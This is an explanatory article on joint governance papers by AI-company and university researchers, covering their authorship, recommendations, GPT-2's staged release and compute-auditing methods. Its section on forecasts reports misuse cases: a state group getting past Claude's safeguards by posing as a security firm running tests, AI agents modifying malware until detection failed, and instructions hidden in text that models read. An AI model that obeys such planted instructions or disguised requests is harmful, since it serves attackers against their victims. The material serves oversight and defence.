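# Joint papers on AI governance by AI company and university researchers

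## What joint lab–academic governance papers are

Since 2018, employees of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published policy proposals with researchers from universities, think tanks and other non-profit bodies. The proposals cover how developers should test their systems, what they should disclose and what duties governments should place on them. Some of the authors have therefore helped draft rules for their own employers, which raises the question of whose agenda the joint proposals advance.

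Regulators of a new technology need expertise that is held largely by private companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which several employees of the companies concerned co-wrote, warned that rules built on such expertise could end up "biased towards pro-industry positions, to the detriment of society". This is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public interest. The paper recommended designing institutions that limit private influence, and seeking detailed input from academia and civil society before putting its proposals into effect.

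A joint paper is a policy proposal whose authors include both AI company staff and researchers at universities or non-profits. The companies that matter most here are the labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Lab and university researchers also write many technical papers together, but those report methods or experiments that other researchers can try to repeat. Joint governance papers address questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a government should license AI models. They also differ from company policy statements, which a company issues and answers for, and from open letters, which a few people write and hundreds or thousands of others sign to show that they agree. The researchers named on a joint paper have worked on the text, but they need not agree with all of it.

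Some authors can't be classed simply as company or academic researchers because they have ties to both. The regulation paper lists Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, under both the University of Toronto and OpenAI. Yonadav Shavit appears under Harvard, with a note that he did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

### The four main papers

Four joint papers are the best known. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed how people might use AI to attack others and possible responses. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about their systems. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (May 2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued for testing whether models could cause harm on a very large scale. Anderljung and colleagues (July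 2023) proposed regulating "frontier AI", their term for highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

| Paper | Date | Corresponding or lead authors, with employers as listed | Convening event | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | February 2018 | Miles Brundage (Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; Arizona State University); Shahar Avin (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge) | Workshop in Oxford, 19–20 February 2017 | Policymakers; AI researchers and engineers |
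| Brundage and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | April 2020 | Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger (OpenAI); Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield (two Cambridge research centres); Jasmine Wang (Mila; McGill University) | Workshop in San Francisco, April 2019 | AI developers, standards bodies and public funders; also users and civil society |
| Shevlane and colleagues, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | May 2023 | Toby Shevlane (Google DeepMind) | Online discussion and one-day workshop, February 2023 | Developers of the most capable models; policymakers |
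| Anderljung and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation* | July 2023 | Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI; Center for a New American Security); Anton Korinek (Brookings Institution; University of Virginia; Centre for the Governance of AI) | Workshop on a draft | Governments and regulators |

The audience changed over the five years. Much of the advice in the 2018 and 2020 papers is for the people who build AI systems, while the regulation paper is mainly for governments, which can compel those people to act.

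Corresponding authors answer readers' questions and are a poor guide to who led the work. The regulation paper's two corresponding authors both came from outside the labs. But the contribution notes on its title page credit three people, Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, with writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction, and Leung and O'Keefe worked at OpenAI. GovAI's *Webinar* (2023) on the paper also presented Anderljung and O'Keefe as its lead authors.

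### From workshop to paper

The 2018 report began with an invitation-only event, as later papers would in one form or another. Brundage and Avin co-chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which two Cambridge centres and one Oxford institute organised. It ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and set the focus for the writing by voting on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted the report and sent it to all the attendees and other experts.

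Brundage and colleagues list 36 participants in that workshop. The title page names 26 authors, 16 of whom attended. Seven participants came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Microsoft, but of these only the two from OpenAI became authors. Nobody recorded why the other five did not, and lack of time would explain it as well as company caution. The participant list also doesn't show who stayed for the vote, so a reader cannot tell how much lab staff influenced the choice of measures.

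More is known about how the 2020 report was written, because Brundage and colleagues described the process in an appendix. The organisers first wrote a white paper that identified several dimensions of trust in AI development, then brought together experts in those dimensions. Thirty-five people from universities, industry labs and civil society groups attended a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Some chose to join the writing, which the five corresponding authors led. After a first round of drafting and editing, those five looked for new authors with expertise that the workshop had lacked.

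Specialists drafted the subsections on the mechanisms they knew, and the group revised these heavily as comments came in. Outside reviewers checked parts of the report for clarity and accuracy, but the report as a whole never went through formal peer review. Partly in response to the reviewers' comments, the group narrowed the subject from trust in AI development in general to "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to support or undermine them.

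The paper ended up with 59 authors, only 14 of whom had attended the workshop. Most contributors joined after a few people had chosen the topic, written the background paper and drawn up the guest list, which matters when judging whose agenda such a paper advances. A specialist who drafts three pages on secure hardware has considerable influence over those pages but little over whether a policy report should cover secure hardware at all. However, the narrowing of the subject is evidence that people outside the core group could still change the direction of the whole project.

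The organisers acknowledged that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women and that people of colour, especially women of colour, were under-represented. They wrote that the meeting would have gained from more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities and a wider range of countries, politics and religions. The report also notes that many of the existing ethical principles for AI were written by Western academics and technology company employees, who also make up much of its own author list. It adds that such principles need not represent the interests of humanity as a whole.

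The two 2023 papers departed somewhat from this pattern. Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants of two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on tests for dangerous capabilities, which Leung co-organised with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux. Anderljung and colleagues described a workshop on a draft of their regulation paper. In Oxford, by contrast, participants had helped decide what the report would be about. People who first see a proposal as a draft can improve parts of it, but usually find it harder to change its premise.

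### What an author's name stands for

Groups this large were unlikely to agree on everything, so the 2020 report carries a note that its authors contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which could mean writing, research or review for a single section. Under the note, inclusion as an author "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", except for the corresponding authors. The 2023 regulation paper has a similar note, but it makes no exception for the lead authors and adds that an author's participation does not imply endorsement by their employer. It also lists taking part in the workshop on the draft as a contribution.

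A person's name on the title page of a joint paper is good evidence that they worked on it, but weak evidence that they support any particular recommendation in it. To learn a company's position at the time, readers have to look at what the company itself said and did.

The notes reflect real disagreement as well as legal caution. The 2018 report acknowledges that many disagreements remained among its authors. Anderljung and colleagues disagreed even about how to define their central term, frontier AI. They defined it by the danger a model might pose, but some of them would have preferred to define it by whether a developer was trying to push AI capabilities beyond what existed. The choice affects which companies a law would cover.

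The labs publicly associated themselves with the papers. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the evaluation paper, Shevlane (2023) called it "our latest paper", co-authored with colleagues elsewhere. OpenAI listed *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) among its own publications on 6 July 2023. Posting a paper falls well short of adopting its proposals, and the Center for a New American Security, which builds no AI models, also put *Frontier AI Regulation* on its website that day. OpenAI showed stronger support for the 2020 report when it announced that it would be looking to adopt several of the recommended mechanisms, a statement that can be checked against what the company did afterwards.

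### The organisations that recur

A handful of organisations appear on paper after paper.

- OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, had staff among the authors of all four.
- Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory; its researchers led the evaluation paper and contributed to the regulation paper.
- The Future of Humanity Institute was an Oxford University research group that studied large-scale threats to humanity's future. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside it in 2018 and became independent in 2021, according to Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*.
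- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge University, studies dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation. Avin, its researcher, is the only person who is an author of all four papers.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that works on government policy for extreme risks, and its Jess Whittlestone is an author of both 2023 papers.
- The Center for a New American Security is a Washington think tank on defence and security policy, with authors on every paper except the one on evaluation.

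Some authors also moved between these organizations. Brundage was at Oxford for the 2018 report and at OpenAI for the 2020 one. Leung moved from Oxford to OpenAI between 2020 and 2023. Allan Dafoe was at Oxford for the 2018 and 2020 reports and at Google DeepMind for the evaluation paper. An author listed as an academic on one paper may therefore be listed as company staff on the next.

### Three views of whose agenda the papers advanced

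The most favourable view is that the papers served the public, because company staff supplied technical knowledge that governments lacked and outside researchers helped turn it into rules that could restrain the companies. Critics of industry power think the largest developers benefited most, since costly requirements such as licences would be harder for smaller rivals to meet. Other critics, many from AI ethics, think the papers mainly advanced the priorities of a movement concerned with extreme risks, at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm.

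## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is the oldest of the four papers and the easiest to check against later events, because it contains forecasts. Brundage and colleagues predicted that progress in AI would change security threats in three ways unless defences kept up. Existing attacks would become cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. AI would make possible new attacks that no human could manage unaided. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

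They derived this from six properties of AI. It is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve good and bad ends. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them. AI is also often efficient and scalable, since a trained system can do a task more cheaply than a person and can do more of it with extra computing power or copies. New methods also spread fast, sometimes within days. These three properties are why familiar attacks should multiply. New attacks become possible because AI can outperform people at some tasks. It can also keep an attacker anonymous and far from the victim, which makes attacks harder to trace and perhaps makes people more willing to consider them. Lastly, AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so anyone who deploys one takes on new weaknesses. For example, changing a few pixels in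 a picture of a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it.

The main digital example was spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a personal message, often posing as a friend or colleague, to trick someone into giving up information or money. Researching each victim takes skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. Software that did the research and writing would remove the need to choose. For physical security, the authors considered large swarms of drones. No team of people could steer every drone in such a swarm, but software might, which would let one person mount an attack that used to need many. In politics, they pointed to authoritarian governments that already held data on most of their citizens but found it too expensive to use efficiently. AI could cut that cost by picking out the recordings and people worth an official's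 attention.

### What the report left out

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years of publication. They left out accidents, indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and other unintended harms, such as those that might follow if competing developers cut corners on safety.

These limits kept the subject manageable but excluded what some people at the Oxford workshop considered the biggest threat from AI, the concentration of power in the organisations that provide it. The authors mentioned this view in an appendix and set the problem aside as systemic. The report's focus on what people outside OpenAI might do with AI is weak evidence of company influence, since only three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI and the report does discuss how media platforms could manipulate public opinion.

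### Recommendations

The authors made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. The authors' example was red teaming, in which experts attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
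4. Everyone involved should bring a wider range of people into the discussion, including civil society and the general public.

None of the report's recommendations would bind a company. Brundage and colleagues cautioned policymakers against measures that impede research, unless the benefits were commensurate. They described the report as exploratory and named four areas for further study rather than make specific proposals that might not be viable. The areas were learning from the cybersecurity community, different models of openness, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and technical and policy solutions. An appendix raises questions that go further than the recommendations, such as whether governments should hold developers liable for malicious use, or monitor computing hardware somewhat as they monitor nuclear material.

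### Rethinking openness

The ideas about openness departed furthest from academic norms. Machine-learning researchers usually put their papers online, often with the source code. Brundage and colleagues accepted that this helps researchers build on each other's work, but noted that it also gives attackers new tools. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or abandon publication for security reasons, and suggested studying three arrangements.

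Under pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would consider what might go wrong if a capability became widely available before deciding how much to release. They could keep the work secret, publish it in full, or release only part of it. A rough description of a method leaves an imitator with a lot of work, while a trained model with code and a tutorial leaves very little. Computer security researchers already made such choices, often publishing a demonstration that a flaw exists without a working tool to exploit it. The authors imagined institutions that would hold back an AI result until safeguards were ready and ensure that its discoverers still got credit.

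With central access licensing, people could use a capability on the provider's computers without receiving the underlying code. The provider could limit how fast they used it, forbid malicious uses in its terms and take legal action against anyone who broke them. The third arrangement was restricted sharing, in which developers would give a hazardous capability, such as automated hacking, only to organisations that met certain conditions, which might include having good security and agreeing to random inspections. If these organisations found no harm in wider release, the developer would publish the capability.

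The authors acknowledged that each arrangement has drawbacks. Restrictions slow research and hinder legitimate uses, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a model by sending it many queries. Central access was also a business model that companies were already adopting. The authors warned developers against citing misuse to justify secrecy when their real motive was competition, and asked anyone who restricted publication to explain their reasons publicly.

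### The GPT-2 experiment

A year later, OpenAI put some of this into practice. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a text, which can therefore generate passages of its own. The company worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, training data and training code.

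Three of the announcement's seven authors, Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2018 report. Two of the report's other authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, gave feedback on drafts of the announcement. The report's lead author had gone to work at the company, which suggests one way a joint paper's ideas can reach a company, though it doesn't prove that the report caused the decision.

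OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Before releasing the larger versions publicly, OpenAI gave research groups at four institutions early access to them, in some cases under a legal agreement. This early access resembled the restricted sharing discussed in the 2018 report.

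OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was controversial among machine-learning researchers. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the fast.ai website, set out a case for releasing the model, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that researchers had to consider how people might misuse what they released. A group at Brown University objected by building and publishing a similar model, partly to show that this was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also planned to publish a replication, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. If students could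 rebuild the model, withholding it would at best delay its spread, and OpenAI had claimed little more than that at the start.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised another objection, that outside auditors might fear losing early access to a model if they published unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access, a decision OpenAI had made on its own.

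When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so OpenAI judged that releasing the largest model added little risk. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI also concluded that coordination between developers on publication was difficult but possible, since Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had held back large models of their own.

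The experiment could not show whether the delay had prevented anything. Perhaps it gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues found that consistently producing convincing messages still took considerable human oversight, which favours the second explanation. They also relied largely on monitoring public forums, where they were unlikely to see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

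A developer also cannot always keep to its release schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The dispute over open models resumed on a larger scale with the 2023 papers.

### How the forecasts fared

Much of the recent evidence on malicious use comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is now led by Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report. Anthropic can observe misuse that outsiders can't, but it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical ones. Such cases can show that a kind of attack happens, but not how common it is.

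The forecast that AI would let less skilled people carry out serious attacks has held. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Its 2026 report described a political activist and several criminals who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. The company judged that these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

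Automation has also advanced much as the authors expected. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the activity it described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Paul, Weiss's summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations and that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. Ten months later Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked in a similar way.

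In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to generate many variants of a malicious program and learn which ones got past security tools. Anthropic has since found a case that closely matches this, in which a group it linked to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to keep modifying it until it escaped detection.

Whether these attacks came late depends on which passage of the report counts as its forecast. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to start using machine learning soon, and cited a survey in which 62% of attendees at a security conference expected AI attacks within a year, but they put widespread malicious use five or more years away. Simpler uses may have gone unnoticed, since investigators often can't tell automated work from human work. But the first publicly reported campaign run largely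 by AI came more than two years after the end of the five-year period the report covered.

The forecast that attacks would become harder to trace has proved only partly right. Anthropic reported that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because individuals can now do what once took a state. But it still linked several operations to known groups, partly because the attackers were careless. AI systems have also become targets, though attackers exploit different weaknesses than in the 2018 example of altered road signs. Attackers now hide instructions in text that a model will read, and the Chinese group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests.

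The political forecasts are harder to judge. Anthropic's 2026 cases include state propaganda institutions and systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, so governments and others have tried the uses the report warned about. The cases don't show whether these efforts changed public debate or strengthened any regime. There is even less evidence about physical attacks. Anthropic reported attempts to use Claude in developing conventional weapons, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentioned work on weapons software. But a company that sees only what users ask of its model can't easily tell whether drone swarms or repurposed robots have become common in attacks.

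Anthropic's reports also offer a partial test of central access licensing. Because Anthropic controls access to Claude, it could find and ban the 832 accounts it studied for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But it often did so only after they had done damage. The Russian group had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, and one criminal spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen key to an AI service.

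## The 2020 report on making developers' claims checkable

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned, but outsiders can't easily check the number or find out what misuse the company missed. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues addressed this kind of problem across the industry. By then more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published ethical principles. These principles are not binding, it is often unclear what they require in practice, and outsiders rarely have the information to tell whether a company follows them. Critics had started to accuse companies of "ethics washing".

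The report compared AI with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not because it advertises that safety matters. The report added that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards can fail. AI developers had published plenty of principles but had few similar safeguards to back them up.

### What makes a claim verifiable

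Brundage and colleagues thought that claims about AI were often too vague to assess with public information. They required a verifiable claim to be falsifiable. An appendix lists some claims that a developer might make. One is that the company will follow its own rules for using data, which an outsider with access to its records could check. Another is that the company will broadly act in society's interests, and it is hard to think of a record that would settle that.

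Computer scientists also use "verification" in a stricter sense. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip has a certain property, given some assumptions. Engineers have done this for safety-critical systems for decades, but it is much harder with machine learning. Somebody first has to define the property mathematically, and nobody has a mathematical definition of, for example, a pedestrian. Most models in use in 2020 were also too large for the techniques that existed then. Researchers had more success with the ordinary code around a model. Some analysed YOLO, a common program for recognising objects in images, and found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. Fixing these would make the program less likely to crash but wouldn't show that it recognises objects correctly. The 2020 report therefore deals mostly with claims that nobody can prove for certain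 but that evidence can make more or less likely.

The report uses a method from safety engineering to organise such evidence. A regulator may refuse to certify a nuclear power plant until the operator produces an assurance case, a documented argument that the plant is safe. Engineers often build these from claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its translation service keeps customers' documents private. Its evidence might be server logs showing that it deletes each document within an hour. The argument linking the two is that deleting a document from those servers removes every copy. An auditor can then question the logs or ask about backups. Anything the company asserts without support counts as an assumption, so the method also shows where people have to take the company's word.

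### Who should do what

Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms, each with one recommendation.

| Mechanism | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | A coalition of developers and other interested groups | Set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits |
| Red teaming | AI developers | Look for risks in their own systems, and share methods and tools |
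| Bias and safety bounties | AI developers | Try out payments to outsiders who find problems |
| Incident sharing | AI developers | Share more about cases in which AI caused or could have caused harm |
| Audit trails | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop record-keeping requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Interpretability | AI developers and research funders | Support research into how models work, especially for risk assessment and auditing |
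| Privacy-preserving machine learning | AI developers | Develop, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or agree on best practice |
| High-precision compute measurement | One or more labs | Measure the computing power behind one project in great detail |
| Computing power for academia | Government funding bodies | Spend substantially more on it |

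None of these recommendations would legally bind a company. Half are addressed to AI developers alone, and only the last is addressed to governments alone. The requests to developers are modest. One lab could satisfy the one on compute measurement by studying a single project and reporting whether others could do the same. The first recommendation is only for research into auditing, so no developer is asked to submit to an audit.

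This was convenient for the companies whose staff helped write the report. But a developer could hardly have submitted to a standard AI audit in 2020, because nobody had established how to do one. The report also said that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it.

### Institutional mechanisms

The first four mechanisms are meant to change people's incentives and make their behaviour easier to see. Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as personal data or a system that criminals could misuse, but secrecy can also help them avoid scrutiny. An independent third-party auditor sees the confidential material and reports whether the developer's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues described several arrangements, from a government-backed body that can impose penalties to a private firm of experts. They also discussed a "regulatory market",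 in which a government sets the outcomes and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight.

The report left open who would pay for audits. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. The report's authors hoped that concern for reputation would keep auditors honest, as it helps to do in financial accounting. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version that 12 of them published in *Science*, added that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

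The 2018 report had recommended red teaming, which can reveal problems that a developer hasn't thought of, and by 2020 a growing number of labs had their own red teams. But outsiders learn little from a red team's existence unless the company shows what the team did. Brundage and colleagues suggested that red teamers from different organisations form a professional community, so that smaller companies could share the cost and everyone could learn about common forms of attack. Companies might not want to reveal confidential information to such a group, however, and if all its members worked in the same way, they could miss the same problems.

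Software companies offer bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, and pay more for serious ones. AI had no equivalent in 2020, so people who found a biased system often went to the press or social media. Academic researchers had found bias without such a scheme, including racial bias in a health-care algorithm that affected millions of patients. Avin and colleagues reported that in July 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could find biases in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures. Bias can be harder to deal with than a security flaw, because the company may have no ready fix. A bounty may also attract too few skilled people to give much assurance, and a badly specified one can lead people to work on the wrong problems.

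Incident sharing is difficult because a company that admits to a failure gets bad publicity, while its competitors learn from the failure without that harm. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral third party collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names before adding the reports to a shared database. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose staff included several of the authors, had started a database from public information. However, nobody can tell from a list of incidents how many a company has left out. Avin and colleagues wrote that incident sharing could become a legal requirement, and saw anonymous reporting as a way to encourage it until then.

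Shared red teaming and incident reports also require competitors to cooperate, which can break competition law. An appendix to the 2020 report describes a case in which American engineers defended a restriction on competition by arguing that competing on price was unsafe. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument. According to the report, labs could still work together on safety, but would need rules about what they could share and shouldn't use verification as cover for agreements that harm consumers.

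### Software mechanisms

An audit trail is a traceable record of how people designed, tested and used a system. Flight recorders on commercial aircraft serve a similar purpose, and in many industries technical standards specify which records a company must keep. No such standards existed for AI, so an investigator studying a self-driving car crash might find that nobody had logged the relevant decisions. Brundage and colleagues wanted standards bodies to decide what developers should record and to publish the standards free of charge. More complete records cost more to keep, and records are poor evidence if the developer can alter them.

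Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. A model might correctly identify a wolf in a photograph because of the snow in the background. It would then probably mislabel other snowy pictures, but a user couldn't guess that from the correct answer. Researchers can sometimes detect the problem by marking the parts of the picture that influenced the model.

A useful explanation has to make sense to its reader and be faithful to what the model did. Faithfulness is difficult to test, because anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Brundage and colleagues warned that a clear but wrong explanation could create trust that the system didn't deserve. Interpretability would then mislead anyone using it to check a company's claims.

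Privacy-preserving machine learning is a group of techniques for training or using a model without exposing personal data. In federated learning, the data stays on people's phones or on an organisation's own computers, and only updates to the model leave those devices. But a model can memorise some of its training data, which someone may later extract. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise.

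In a survey, for example, the noise can come from coin flips. Each participant flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails flip again and say yes or no according to the second flip. Nobody can tell whether any one person's yes is true. But about a quarter of all participants will say yes because of the second flip, so if 40% say yes in total, about 15% did so because they were answering truthfully. Only about half of the participants were answering truthfully, so the real share is about 30%.

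Neither technique stops someone from stealing the model. Encrypted computation can, because the model stays encrypted while it runs, but it needs more computing power and communication. In 2020, few developers outside large technology companies had the skills to use these methods. Brundage and colleagues hoped that free software and common tests would help. They also noted that a customer may take "private" to mean more than the mathematics guarantees.

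### Hardware mechanisms

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects the program and data inside it even if an attacker gets into the rest. iPhones store face-recognition data in one. Hardware can also sign a statement about what software it is running, so a customer can check remotely that a cloud provider is running the software it promised. In 2020 enclaves existed for general-purpose chips, but not for the specialised chips that developers increasingly used for machine learning.

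Using an enclave could reduce performance only slightly. In one experiment that Brundage and colleagues cited, each training pass through the data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave instead of 12.3, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. But chip designers might have to repeat the work for every new design, and researchers had already found ways to break into some enclaves.

The authors proposed funding computing power for academics because outsiders often can't afford to test a company's claims. With enough computing power, academics could run their own copy of a large model, try to reproduce a company's results or build free alternatives. Companies already donated some computing power, but the authors thought these gifts depended too much on each company's fortunes. Public funding would be expensive, and computing power alone wouldn't help researchers who lacked the company's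 data or code.

High-precision compute measurement would let outsiders see how much computing power a developer had used. Developers had no standard way to report this. They combined different kinds of chips, did some calculations more precisely than others and often started from models that someone else had trained. Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one lab to account for all the computing power used in one project. They suggested that an auditor might then notice that an organisation had more computing power than it said it had used, and so discover unreported work. But they opposed requiring such comprehensive reports from everyone, because the accounting has costs and the results might be useful only to experts.

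### Checking a training run

An illustrative example shows what an auditor could learn in this way. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model reads. For each token, training takes about six calculations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that the chips perform, is therefore about:

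6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, as an approximation for some large language models. It also gives a hardware-based method, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieved on average).

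Say the developer used 1,000 chips with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they would perform about 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so the training run should have taken about 4.7 million seconds, or 55 days. The auditor needs to know which chips the developer used, because the same run would take only 17 days with a newer chip that reaches 989 trillion FLOP per second.

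Now suppose the logs show that the chips were busy for 90 days. At 40% utilisation they would have performed about 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 65% more than the claimed training run would need. The developer may have trained the model on more data than it said, or trained a second model that it didn't mention.

The auditor can't identify the cause from the mismatch alone, and there are also innocent explanations. The chips may have been used for testing a model, exploratory research or repeating some calculations to save memory, none of which the European Commission requires developers to count. The developer may also have overestimated its utilisation. If the real figure was 24%, the claimed run would have taken 90 days.

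If the chips ran for only 30 days, they could have done little more than half the necessary work. The model may then be smaller than the developer claimed, or trained on less data. Or the developer may have started from an existing model, or done some of the training on chips that the auditor never saw.

Small differences are harder to interpret. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and an auditor who allowed the same margin here would accept anything from 38 to 71 days. But 30% of this run is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission calculates is enough to train a language model with 2.5 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The margin of error could therefore cover all the compute needed to train a small model.

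Even if the logs showed exactly 55 days, they wouldn't confirm the model's size or the amount of training data. The formula depends only on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model half the size trained on twice as much data would need the same amount of computation. The logs could also be false, or the chips could have been doing something else. The total amount of computation also doesn't show what was in the training data, whether the model is safe or what the developer will do with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper on AI chips, therefore treats measuring computation as a separate technical problem from checking what kind of work the chips did and which model or data they used.

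Later researchers have proposed ways to close some of these gaps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes having chips save snapshots of a model during training and the developer supply records showing how each was produced. An inspector would also track who owns which chips, because a developer could otherwise buy some secretly and train on those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses catching false records by repeating part of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust.

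### The comparison with arms control

Brundage and colleagues thought hardware might one day help countries check on each other as well. Nobody can force a state to keep a treaty the way a government can enforce its laws against a company, so states mostly rely on the threat that if one of them breaks an agreement, the others will too. A state that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume they are cheating and cheat first.

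According to the report, arms control tends to work when it is clear which weapons are banned, when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, when states can check on each other and when few states have to agree. Even a successful ban has limits. Most of the world condemns chemical weapons, but the Syrian government used them to kill civilians and faced few consequences. AI is a difficult case because it is widely available, has both civilian and military uses and has no obvious line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. The report argued that a general ban on military AI was unlikely to succeed, but that bans on particular uses might.

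Computing hardware is easier to control than the other things that go into AI. Code, data and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and each can perform only a limited number of calculations per second. Brundage and colleagues stressed that they were only exploring the idea and that it would face major practical problems. Avin and colleagues left all three hardware mechanisms out of their summary the following year.

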